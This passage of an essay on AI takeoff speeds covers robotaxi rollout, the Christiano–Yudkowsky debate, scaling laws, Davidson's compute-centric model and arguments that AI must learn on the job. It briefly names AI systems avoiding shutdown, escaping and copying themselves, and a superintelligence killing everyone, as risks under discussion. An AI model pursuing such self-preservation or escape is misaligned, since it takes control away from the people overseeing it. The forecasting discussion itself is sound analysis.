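Learning and testing were probably the main obstacles for roughly the first decade, though they did not account for all of the delay. Arizona had welcomed driverless testing since 2015, yet Waymo did not open a driverless service to the public there until 2020. Tesla's start in Texas also suggests that learning and testing were major obstacles. Texas has fewer restrictions on autonomous vehicles than most states, but Tesla still kept safety monitors in its cars for about half a year, and more than a year after launch its cars had driven a total of only 380,000 miles unsupervised.

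Permission has mattered more for recent expansion, especially in California. In August 2026, the state's regulator allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego. Waymo's reports then went from covering five counties to covering 18, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In August 2025, Driving Vision News (2025) thought Waymo's system adapted quickly to new cities and that regulation and logistics might be the bigger obstacle.

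Business and caution also explain part of the slow rollout. In Houston and Dallas, Waymo began driverless rides for people on an interest list in February 2026 and opened to everyone in August. The cars could already drive there without anyone at the wheel, so a lack of basic ability does not explain the six-month gap. Possible reasons include the number of cars, demand and a wish to find problems while the service was small.

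Demand is also limited. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter were driven without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that a million a week was likely by early 2026 if this growth continued. But Waymo gave about 10 million rides in the seven months before May 2026, or roughly 330,000 a week.

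Some of the remaining difficulty is technical. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in mid-2026, and rides in California fell. In the third quarter, its remote staff helped cars there 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. A car without a driver may still need remote staff, which adds to the cost of running it.

### Would a modern model need fewer miles?

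Someone who expects a fast takeoff can reply that Waymo's history is a poor guide because Waymo began with much weaker AI. A modern general model has already learned from text, pictures and video what a school bus or a flooded road is, so it might need far fewer miles to learn to drive, just as a teenager needs relatively few after years of watching the world.

Waymo's recent expansion gives this some support. On 8 July 2026 the company said it would soon begin driverless trips for employees in San Diego and Tampa. By 14 October, 14 weeks later, anyone could ride in either city, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The first public driverless service took 11 years, though the 14 weeks do not include an earlier period of testing with specialists on board. Safety also seems to carry over. Waymo's injury-crash rate was 87% below the human benchmark in Atlanta after 8.6 million miles,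 and 71% below it in Phoenix after 92 million. But this is transfer from driving to more driving, so it does not show how well a model that had learned mainly from text and video would do when it first drove on a road.

Tesla's rapid growth is also ambiguous. Kothari notes that its robotaxi fleet grew from about a dozen cars to more than 1,300 in roughly 18 months, and it reached 10 million miles far sooner than Waymo had. Tesla needed few robotaxi miles before it removed its safety monitors, but it had years of customer driving to learn from. It may have needed just as much real experience and collected it in another way.

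Thirumalai argues that better AI alone is not enough, partly because even the largest models still make things up. Waymo has an interest in this conclusion because it has by far the most driverless miles. A proper test would give a recent general model different amounts of driving data and measure how much it needs to match Waymo's crash rate. Neither company has published such a test.

If a model learned to drive in 20 hours, its developer would still have to show that it was safe. Tesla's robotaxis average about 177 miles a day each. At that rate, a dozen cars would need about 18 years to cover 14 million miles, while 1,300 cars would need about two months. A much better learner could therefore save most of the time spent on learning, but to prove it was safe, its developer would still need either a large fleet or a simulator that regulators and passengers trusted.

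## 2018 to 2025: Forecasts built on computing power

In February 2018, four months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, Paul Christiano wrote an essay arguing that AI would transform the economy gradually, before anyone had superintelligence. At the time, Christiano worked at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote the essay at length and debate it. By then, OpenAI had shown that broad skills could come from text and computing power, and forecasters were starting to treat computing power as the main thing to measure.

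### Christiano's case for gradual takeoff

Christiano expected a slightly worse AI to come before an extremely powerful one, because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the best version. He also expected the worse AI to have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. AI would therefore matter sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because people would already be using the weaker AI and it would have changed the world a great deal before the strongest systems arrived.

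Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even a four-year doubling would be far faster than current growth. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for past cases in which output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found one such case between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, when farming was spreading, but none during the Industrial Revolution. Although estimates of prehistoric output are very rough, the pattern mostly supports Christiano.

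A takeoff could pass this test and still give little warning. In *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, AI can do any work that people do, and its output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, the last few years look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
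| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

With a little growth in human output, the economy doubles between years 0 and 4, then doubles again in year 5, so this counts as a slow takeoff. But AI produces only about 1% of output at the start, and growth looks fairly normal until year 2. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the economy would grow by only about 50% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff would count as fast.

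Christiano also responded to several arguments for expecting a jump. One was that human brains resemble chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano thought this was weak evidence about AI, because evolution had never selected chimpanzees for being good at technology. AI developers would select for usefulness at every stage, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Investment should also make progress smoother. If someone could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, someone else could probably have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a less capable AI that still transformed the world, and made enormous profits.

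He applied the same reasoning to the deployment interval. Existing AI was slow to deploy and very powerful AI would be quick, so he expected systems in between to take an intermediate amount of time. The interval would then shrink in steps that people could observe.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that language models improve very predictably with computing power. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the token that comes next. If developers increase the model's size and its training text in step with computing power, *C*, the loss falls roughly in proportion to *C*^(−0.05). Ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and a thousand times as much by about 29%. Regularities like this, called scaling laws, let a developer estimate what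 a larger training run would achieve before paying for it.

A few months later OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained it to predict text from the web, books and Wikipedia, using about 300 billion tokens. With a few examples in its prompt, it could translate, answer questions, do short sums and write passable news articles. OpenAI had not trained it separately for each task or given it practice at a job.

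GPT-3's success was strong evidence that a model can acquire broad skill without embedded learning of its own. However, much of its training text came from people who had learned by doing, including programmers, doctors and lawyers. GPT-3 could learn from what they wrote down, but it had no chance to act, see the result and try again. Its success therefore did not show how far a model could get in work where people write down little of what they know.

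GPT-3 also showed that progress can be smooth on one measure and look abrupt on another. OpenAI trained versions of several sizes, and the loss fell steadily from the smallest to the largest. But the version with 13 billion weights got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time, while the largest almost always got them right. Yudkowsky later remarked that many abilities had seemed to appear at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

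Scaling laws involve data as well as computing power. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers get the most from their computing power by increasing a model's size and its training text in roughly equal proportion. Training takes about 6 × weights × tokens operations, so a developer with a hundred times as much computing power would train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. A forecast based only on computing power therefore assumes that developers can find enough text or an equally good substitute.

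### Yudkowsky's reply in 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section. He agreed that a slightly weaker system would probably come before the most powerful one, perhaps by only a few hours, but saw no reason to expect the weaker system to matter economically. He argued that no earlier cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that chimpanzees have most of what goes into a human brain but nothing close to a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

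Yudkowsky expected a threshold in self-improving AI, and like Turing, he compared thinking to a nuclear reactor to illustrate it. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new ones, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 over 10,000 generations, but at 1.001 it grows by about the same factor. By this analogy, a small change in an AI's design could make a similarly large difference.

Yudkowsky's other main argument was that laws and institutions would keep weaker AI from having much effect. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, but getting it to people took far longer, so designing one in an hour would not help much. Regulators might need years to approve a true self-driving car, and the same technology that made the car possible might end the world before they did. He expected world output to grow at about 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone. On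 this view, long deployment intervals make takeoff more abrupt for the public, because they hold back every system except the one powerful enough to act without permission.

Christiano replied that AlphaGo had jumped ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had set the standard. By the time AI came close to transforming the world, he expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in it, leaving few cheap breakthroughs. He also expected AI to take over its own development gradually. At some point AI would double the whole field's rate of progress. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. Christiano argued that if a world-ending prototype could appear from nowhere, so could a product earning $100 billion a year. Yudkowsky thought bureaucracy would prevent the product but not the prototype.

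They had trouble finding anything to bet on, because Yudkowsky's confident predictions concerned only the very end. One candidate was Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had released the month before. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was still almost useless, and guessed that its income would quickly reach a little under $10 million a year and then double annually. Doubling from $10 million in 2022 would give $80 million in 2025. By the end of 2025, the coding assistants Cursor and Claude Code were each earning at a rate of about $1 billion a year. Christiano had correctly expected coding AI to become valuable well before superintelligence, but its income grew much faster than he guessed. Yudkowsky had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two would surprise him much, so he deserves little credit or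 blame for the result.

They did record one clear disagreement two months later, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025).

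Christiano had written in advance that this result might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort than on smooth scaling. But he had also called it a weak test of whether progress is continuous, since developers had invested little in proving theorems and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thought the medals were weak evidence of new capabilities, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Yudkowsky had considered the result about twice as likely as Christiano had, a fairly small difference for judging between their views of the future.

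### Davidson's model of 2023

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) quantified the gradual view. Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, built a model to estimate the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to full automation. The model divides the increase in effective compute needed for that transition by the rate at which effective compute grows. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so it doubles if better algorithms let a developer train the same model with half the chips.

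Davidson's best guess for the distance was a factor of 10,000, with anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. OpenAI had used about 300 times as much computing power to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. The relationship between brain size and intelligence suggested a factor of only about 100. Davidson treated these clues as the weak evidence they are.

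Developers cover the distance by increasing three quantities:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson expected human investment alone to raise the product about fivefold a year once the world recognised AI's economic potential. Growth would slow to about 2.5-fold a year when the largest training run could no longer take a growing share of the world's AI chips. At an average of roughly threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years. Davidson then made the calculation more realistic in stages.

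| Calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple version | 8 |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| Adding AI's help with research and the economy | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied assumptions | 3 |

AI's help makes such a large difference because of a feedback loop. Automating research speeds it up, which raises effective compute and lets AI automate more tasks, including more research. AI also makes the economy larger, which leaves more money for training. If AI takes over a fraction *x* of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises output by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). If AI labour is so plentiful that its own tasks get done almost without limit, Davidson's best guess is that output could rise by a factor of up to 1/(1 − *x*)³, with the remaining human tasks preventing a larger gain. On these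 estimates, automating 20% of research would speed it up by a factor of between 1.25 and 2, automating half by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters by between 4 and 64.

Davidson described the simple eight-year calculation as roughly what would happen if developers used their AI only for demonstrations. Real-world use therefore speeds up takeoff in this model, but only by supplying labour and money. The model's AI systems do not learn from their work.

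Takeoff lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years in the middle 80% of simulations. The median was 2.9 years, but it fell to 1.7 with a much lower estimate of the computing power needed for full automation.

In Davidson's model, smooth progress may narrowly fail Christiano's test for slow takeoff. The median doubling time of world output in the simulations is 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, 2.4 years when it is two years away, and 0.7 years when it is one year away. If growth rises evenly between those points, output increases about 1.8-fold in the four years before it first doubles in one year, slightly less than the doubling the test requires. This estimate is rough because each median may come from a different simulation. Davidson also thought the growth rates were too high because the model ignores delays in deployment.

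Davidson agreed with Christiano that slower takeoff can mean earlier AI. Suppose full automation needs a fixed amount of effective compute. If automating 20% of tasks needs far less, useful but limited AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research. Full automation then comes sooner, even though takeoff lasts longer.

### How Davidson treated delays in use

By Davidson's definition, AI can "readily" do a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to it and could do so within a year of making it a priority. Apart from this allowance for delay, the model assumes that people use AI as soon as it is capable enough and there are enough chips to run it.

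Davidson adjusted the model's results by judgement, estimating that takeoff would last about 30% longer because of delays in using AI for research, reassigning workers and doing laborious jobs such as gathering data. He also raised the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year by about 10 percentage points, mainly because AI might make a sudden jump that the model could not represent.

Davidson expected chip production and AI research to adopt AI quickly, since neither has to win over distrustful customers. In the wider economy, weaker AI would probably take longer to introduce than stronger AI, so the visible effects would arrive late and close together. Davidson thought it plausible that an AI able to kill everyone would exist before AI had actually added $10 trillion a year to world output. This is close to Yudkowsky's prediction, although Davidson reached it with a model in which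 capabilities improve smoothly.

### The software intelligence explosion and *r*

Davidson also guessed that progress from AI as good as human professionals to superintelligence would probably take less than a year, mostly because of software. New chip factories take years to build, but a better algorithm can run on existing chips at once. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating without new chips.

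The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But improvements also become harder to find. For software efficiency to double, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. Dividing by the doubled speed of research gives

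length of the next doubling ÷ length of the last one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

If *r* is 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last one but 0.89 times as long, so progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, it takes 2.38 times as much research and 1.19 times as long, so progress slows. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time.

Davidson guessed in 2023 that the first doubling after AI reached human level would take a month or less, because AI would multiply research effort more than tenfold. Starting from one month, ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, would take the following times:

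| *r* | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.35 months | 6.3 months |
| 1.0 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 25 months |

Progress could therefore be very fast for a while even if *r* is below 1, or fairly slow even if it is above 1. For example, if the first doubling took a year, ten doublings with an *r* of 1.2 would take more than six years. The formula cannot hold forever, because with an *r* of 1.2 it implies infinitely efficient software after about nine times the length of the first doubling. At some point the remaining improvements would have to become much harder to find.

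Nobody knows *r* well. Davidson's 2023 model used about 1.25, which depended on an estimate of past research spending that Davidson called shaky. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates *r* separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It finds a good chance of accelerating progress, but its ranges include values above and below 1, and it describes its measures of research effort and results as very imperfect. Even a precise figure from the past might not apply to AI researchers working with much better software. Researchers only later began to measure how much AI speeds up work inside laboratories.

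Eth and Davidson thought the evidence showed that such an explosion could happen. Davidson's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives about a 60% chance that one would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the field's recent pace, which came from both better software and more computing power, so software would have to make up for the lack of new chips. The percentages are overall guesses that depend on *r*, which is uncertain.

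### Experiments need chips

The main objection is that research also requires experiments. Researchers test their ideas by training models, and a fixed stock of chips can train only a limited number of them. A million AI researchers might think of far more ideas than they could test.

Suppose, for example, that the speed of research is proportional to the square root of the number of AI researchers multiplied by the number of experiments. If software efficiency doubles but the number of experiments stays the same, research goes only 1.41 times as fast. With an *r* of 1.2, the next doubling still requires 1.78 times as much research, so it takes 1.26 times as long, instead of the 0.89 times it would take if research went twice as fast. Progress therefore slows, and it would accelerate only if *r* were above 2.

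Eth and Davidson reply in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing power each experiment needs. If software that is twice as efficient also lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, both quantities in the example double and the ratio returns to 0.89. This works well if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. But if the best models keep growing in effective compute and ideas that succeed in small models often fail in large ones, researchers would have to run larger experiments each time, which could use up the computing power saved.

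Training time is another obstacle, because training a leading model from scratch takes months. More efficient software can shorten the training of a model with a given ability, but a developer that uses the gain to train a better model will still wait months. Eth and Davidson think there are ways around this as well. Developers can sometimes avoid a new training run by letting an existing model work longer on each problem. Davidson's 2023 report cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

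Davidson's 2023 model already included experiments, so a shortage of computing power can hold back software research in the model however much AI labour is available. The disagreement is therefore about how strongly computing power limits research. This is hard to settle from past data because AI companies usually hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, which obscures how much each contributed.

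### Where experience is missing from the equations

None of these equations includes experience gained by working in the world. Effective compute has three factors (software, chips and money), and the formula for *r* includes only research effort and software efficiency. Davidson listed the 2023 model's omission of data and RL environments as a limitation. Data and environments would slow takeoff if they took long to produce and speed it up if developers could produce them quickly. Davidson noted that computing power had been growing much faster than the supply of high-quality data, and analyzed this problem separately in 2026.

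The omission could be large. If all of Davidson's 10,000-fold increase came from bigger training runs, the 2022 scaling result would imply about a hundred times as much training data. Better software would reduce the number of chips required, but it might not reduce the data. For example, doing arithmetic with fewer digits can make training cheaper, but the model still needs just as many examples.

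Davidson's model includes slow tasks only as a reason why training might need more computing power. An AI might have to work for a month on each attempt at a long task, instead of a few seconds, which would use many more chips. But if it spends that month negotiating with a real supplier, much of the time is spent waiting, and more chips would not shorten the wait.

The speed of embedded learning therefore depends on how much of the progress in software is in sample efficiency. Suppose a model needs 1,000 real cases to learn a job, and a firm handles ten a day. If better software lets the model run on a thousandth of the compute but learn no more from each case, learning the job still takes 100 days. If the model also learns a thousand times as much from each case, one case is enough, though both would count as the same gain in effective compute.

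## 2025: The case that AI must learn in use

In 2025 several people argued that AI most needed experience that compute-based forecasts left out, but they meant different kinds of experience. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that AI for important work has to improve inside real organisations, where mistakes have serious consequences. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argued that models cannot improve on the job as people do. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist at OpenAI, expected future AI to learn as well as people, but thought it would still need a period of trial and error after release.

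Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that change will take decades. Patel's and Sutskever's arguments imply a delay until someone builds a better learner, after which change could be very fast.

### What intelligence alone cannot speed up

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had considered a related question in October 2024. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He named five things that would still hold them back:

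| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals take time to grow |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few results to choose between them |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict some chaotic systems far ahead, even with a much better computer |
| People | Clinical trials have rules, and habits change slowly |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

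Amodei thought AI would eventually get around some of these limits. For example, it might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, or make clinical trials more efficient. He guessed that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

These limits apply even to an AI that is already brilliant. They explain why a new drug would take years to test, but they do not show that the AI would need practice on the job before it could design one.

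### Learning inside organisations

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, predicted that AI would transform the economy and society over decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean that they expect small effects. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation of the argument, gives four stages and what slows each one:

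| Stage | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A capable model may still be unreliable, and developers need experience from use |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn new skills, and some uses are dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software personalised for each user | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

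Embedded learning matters most at the product stage. Narayanan thinks AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. A firm adopts a product for limited work, the developer learns from its failures what to fix, and the improved product can handle harder work. When mistakes are costly, each round can be only somewhat larger than the last. Driverless cars are Narayanan and Kapoor's main example.

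They also give a medical example, which the AI Futures Project quotes in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. This is good evidence that developers need to test AI where people will use it, but weaker evidence that a general model would have to learn medicine in hospitals, because the tool was a narrow statistical predictor.

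Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast does not depend on this argument about learning. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They therefore thought neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis. A breakthrough could still count against the claim about learning if a laboratory achieved it without real-world use. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI became able to improve itself.

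The AI Futures Project, whose members expect a fast takeoff, replied that the speed of adoption depends on the most eager users, not the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor thought such figures misleading. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. They also cited a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours.

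Embedded learning depends more on how much developers find out from this use. A doctor might ask ChatGPT whether a treatment plan has any obvious problems, but never report what happened to the patient. ChatGPT could then be very popular among doctors and still learn little medicine from them.

The AI Futures Project also questioned whether AI would always need so much feedback. It pointed out that people learn to drive in months, so learning to drive need not take decades, as it did for driverless cars. If AI became at least as sample-efficient as people, it might learn a great deal from the few hundred million conversations people were having with ChatGPT each day. The group therefore assumed that data efficiency would improve with computing power and better algorithms. This is a strong objection to the assumption that learning will always take decades, though in 2025 nobody had shown how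 to make AI that efficient.

### What would have changed Cotra's and Narayanan's minds

Cotra and Narayanan looked for evidence that would distinguish between their views. Much of their disagreement depended on whether, as Cotra suggested, transfer from simulated tasks and internal deployment could cut the number of real examples needed for long legal work from 10 million to 10,000.

That difference could turn an impractical project into a quick one. If each example takes a lawyer a week, 1,000 lawyers recording their work would need about 190 years to supply ten million examples but only ten weeks to supply 10,000.

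Cotra thought models were bad at two general skills that would make this possible: noticing and correcting their own mistakes, and learning from small amounts of data. If both skills reached human level, AI could become reliable in many jobs at once, without developers having to remove the errors from each job separately. Narayanan agreed that reliability did not have to take a long time, although he thought it probably would. He had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone would make AI reliable.

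They discussed several results that could show who was right:

| Possible result | What Narayanan thought of it |
|---|---|
| A small team builds an agent that can reliably shop or plan a wedding, but is too slow and expensive to sell | It would be very convincing, because costs would soon fall |
| A laboratory develops a real-world skill with little or no real-world practice | It would be the most convincing kind of experiment |
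| A general personal assistant works out of the box | It would be a big shift, because it would mean solving about half a dozen problems at once |
| A model becomes fluent in an unfamiliar language from a phrasebook | It would be strong evidence of efficient learning |
| AI companies let their systems lead teams and control significant spending | It would substantially change his views |

Cotra knew of an attempt at the language test, but found it unsatisfying because the model did not become fluent. She also wanted to know whether transfer would extend to more dangerous skills, such as making money or avoiding shutdown. Narayanan thought it safer to assume that every model could escape and copy itself.

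Narayanan tested each new model by playing rock-paper-scissors with it and letting it go first, so he won every time. When he asked why he was so good, a model would suggest that he could read robot minds. It failed to account for the fact that players normally move at the same time, while people in a chat take turns. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, identified that he was choosing moves to beat it but was still confused about the turns. Narayanan doubted that better reasoning could make up for such missing knowledge, but said he would change his mind if experiments showed that it could.

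Cotra did not name an equally specific result that would change her view, but her scenario suggests one. If models trained on many more simulated tasks still needed just as much real data for each new job, transfer would be weak.

Narayanan agreed with Cotra that the leading companies were aiming for a general system, but thought they had needed to put much more work into products than they had hoped. AI as Normal Technology later gave the example of OpenAI engineers who work with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on advice about pesticides. This shows that OpenAI was willing to help customers adopt its models, but it could have done so more for the income than for the experience.

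They disagreed partly because they were asking about different events. Narayanan was mostly asking when AI would have changed the whole economy, which depends on cautious hospitals and law firms adopting it. Cotra was asking when AI would first have some enormous effect, perhaps through illegal use. That could happen while most firms were still deciding whether to adopt it.

### Silver and Sutton's "Era of Experience"

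In April 2025, David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, also argued that AI would have to learn from experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they wrote that developers had used up most of the human data that could improve their best models, or soon would. They expected further gains to come from AI that acts, sees what happens and learns from it. This AI would learn over months or years, not just within short conversations.

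Silver and Sutton wanted rewards to come from measurable results. At the time, people often rated an AI's answer without seeing what happened when someone acted on it. If a person judges a cake recipe only by reading it, the AI cannot discover that an odd-looking recipe makes a better cake. A person who eats the cake can give more useful feedback. If a user wants to get fitter, the AI might combine their heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, then adjust the combination if they are unhappy with the result.

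Their main example, however, involved no learning in the outside world. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then produced about 100 million more by practising with software that checks proofs. Experience in Silver and Sutton's sense can be simulated when a computer can check the result, so their argument supports Narayanan only in areas where a computer can't check the result. They expected delays in those areas too, and suggested that the time needed for physical experiments might naturally slow AI that improves itself.

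### Patel: models do not improve on the job

Dwarkesh Patel based his June 2025 essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) partly on his own attempts to use AI. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and he rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. A human editor might also start at five, but would get better by noticing small things and learning what the audience liked. The models started each session with the same abilities.

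Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student plays once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the next has only written notes about what went wrong. No set of notes would enable a beginner to play well. Models sometimes gave good suggestions after Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs, but they lost what they had learned when the session ended. Some coding tools summarised long sessions to save space. Patel found that his tool would then undo improvements because the summary did not explain why they had been made.

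Patel therefore disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about why large firms had not changed more. He blamed the models more than cautious managers. If AI progress stopped, he expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear, even if developers collected more data on each job.

Patel also doubted that AI would soon learn to use computers reliably for long tasks. Developers had far less data on computer use than on text. Practice was slow, because a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. If each training step has to wait for a two-hour attempt, 360 steps take 30 days, however many copies practise in parallel. Developers can reduce the wait by updating the model without waiting for every attempt to finish, or by judging partial progress.

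Patel thought there was an even chance that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including finding receipts and emailing people for invoices. He gave 2032 as the equivalent date for AI that could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast page that Patel was exaggerating the difference between people and models. He thought people mostly learn on the job by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. In his view, AI was worse at judging its own work and learned less from each attempt, but it was improving at both. He thought some simple extra training would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems. In software engineering, he thought AI failed mostly because it was confused or bad at managing long tasks, so learning on the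 job was not yet the main obstacle.

In December 2025 Patel made a stronger argument in *Thoughts on AI progress*. AI companies were paying for large numbers of RL environments that taught models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. If models would soon learn such skills on the job, Patel thought, there was little point in teaching them in advance. If they would not, human-level AI was not close.

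Patel gave the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher thought it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replied that people are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training process for every small part of their job.

This argument is good evidence about what models could not do in 2025, but weaker evidence about how long the problem would last. A company might build RL environments because they bring in money now, or because better coding models help its researchers, even if it expects a better way of learning in a few years. Patel himself expected much faster progress by November 2026.

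### Sutskever: a fast learner that still has to learn

In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel (2025) interviewed Sutskever in November. Sutskever had left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion. He thought the central problem was that models are much worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations.

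Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He expected the second to have the better career, and thought models were a more extreme version of the first. Companies often chose training tasks that resembled the tests they wanted to score well on. A model could therefore do very well on a test and still introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

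Sutskever thought more computing power would not be enough. Training text was running out, and he doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that scaling would keep improving models, but something important would still be missing.

People show that better learning is possible. Evolution might explain why they see and move so well, but their ancestors had no need for mathematics or computer programming. Sutskever took people's ability to learn these subjects as a sign that the brain has a better general method of learning. He thought a machine could have one too, although it might be harder to build if brain cells do more computing than researchers believe.

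People seem to have a good sense of how they are doing. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a learner driver can feel unsure before hitting anything. In AI, a value function provides this sense by estimating, during an attempt, how well the attempt is likely to end. It could shorten the two-hour wait that worried Patel. Sutskever expected value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient, but did not think they would solve the deeper problem of generalisation.

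Sutskever pictured superintelligence as an extremely able 15-year-old who is eager to learn but does not know much yet. After release, copies would learn to be programmers or doctors by trial and error. Patel's claim was about existing models, whereas the AI that Sutskever imagined could learn on the job very well. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, Sutskever's picture does not imply that each job would take decades. Sutskever guessed that a system able to learn like a person, and so become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away.

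Safe Superintelligence had planned to work towards superintelligence without selling weaker products first. Sutskever still saw advantages in avoiding the competition, but he had come to think it more important to release AI gradually, because people find very powerful AI hard to imagine until they see it.

### How a late start could become a fast takeoff

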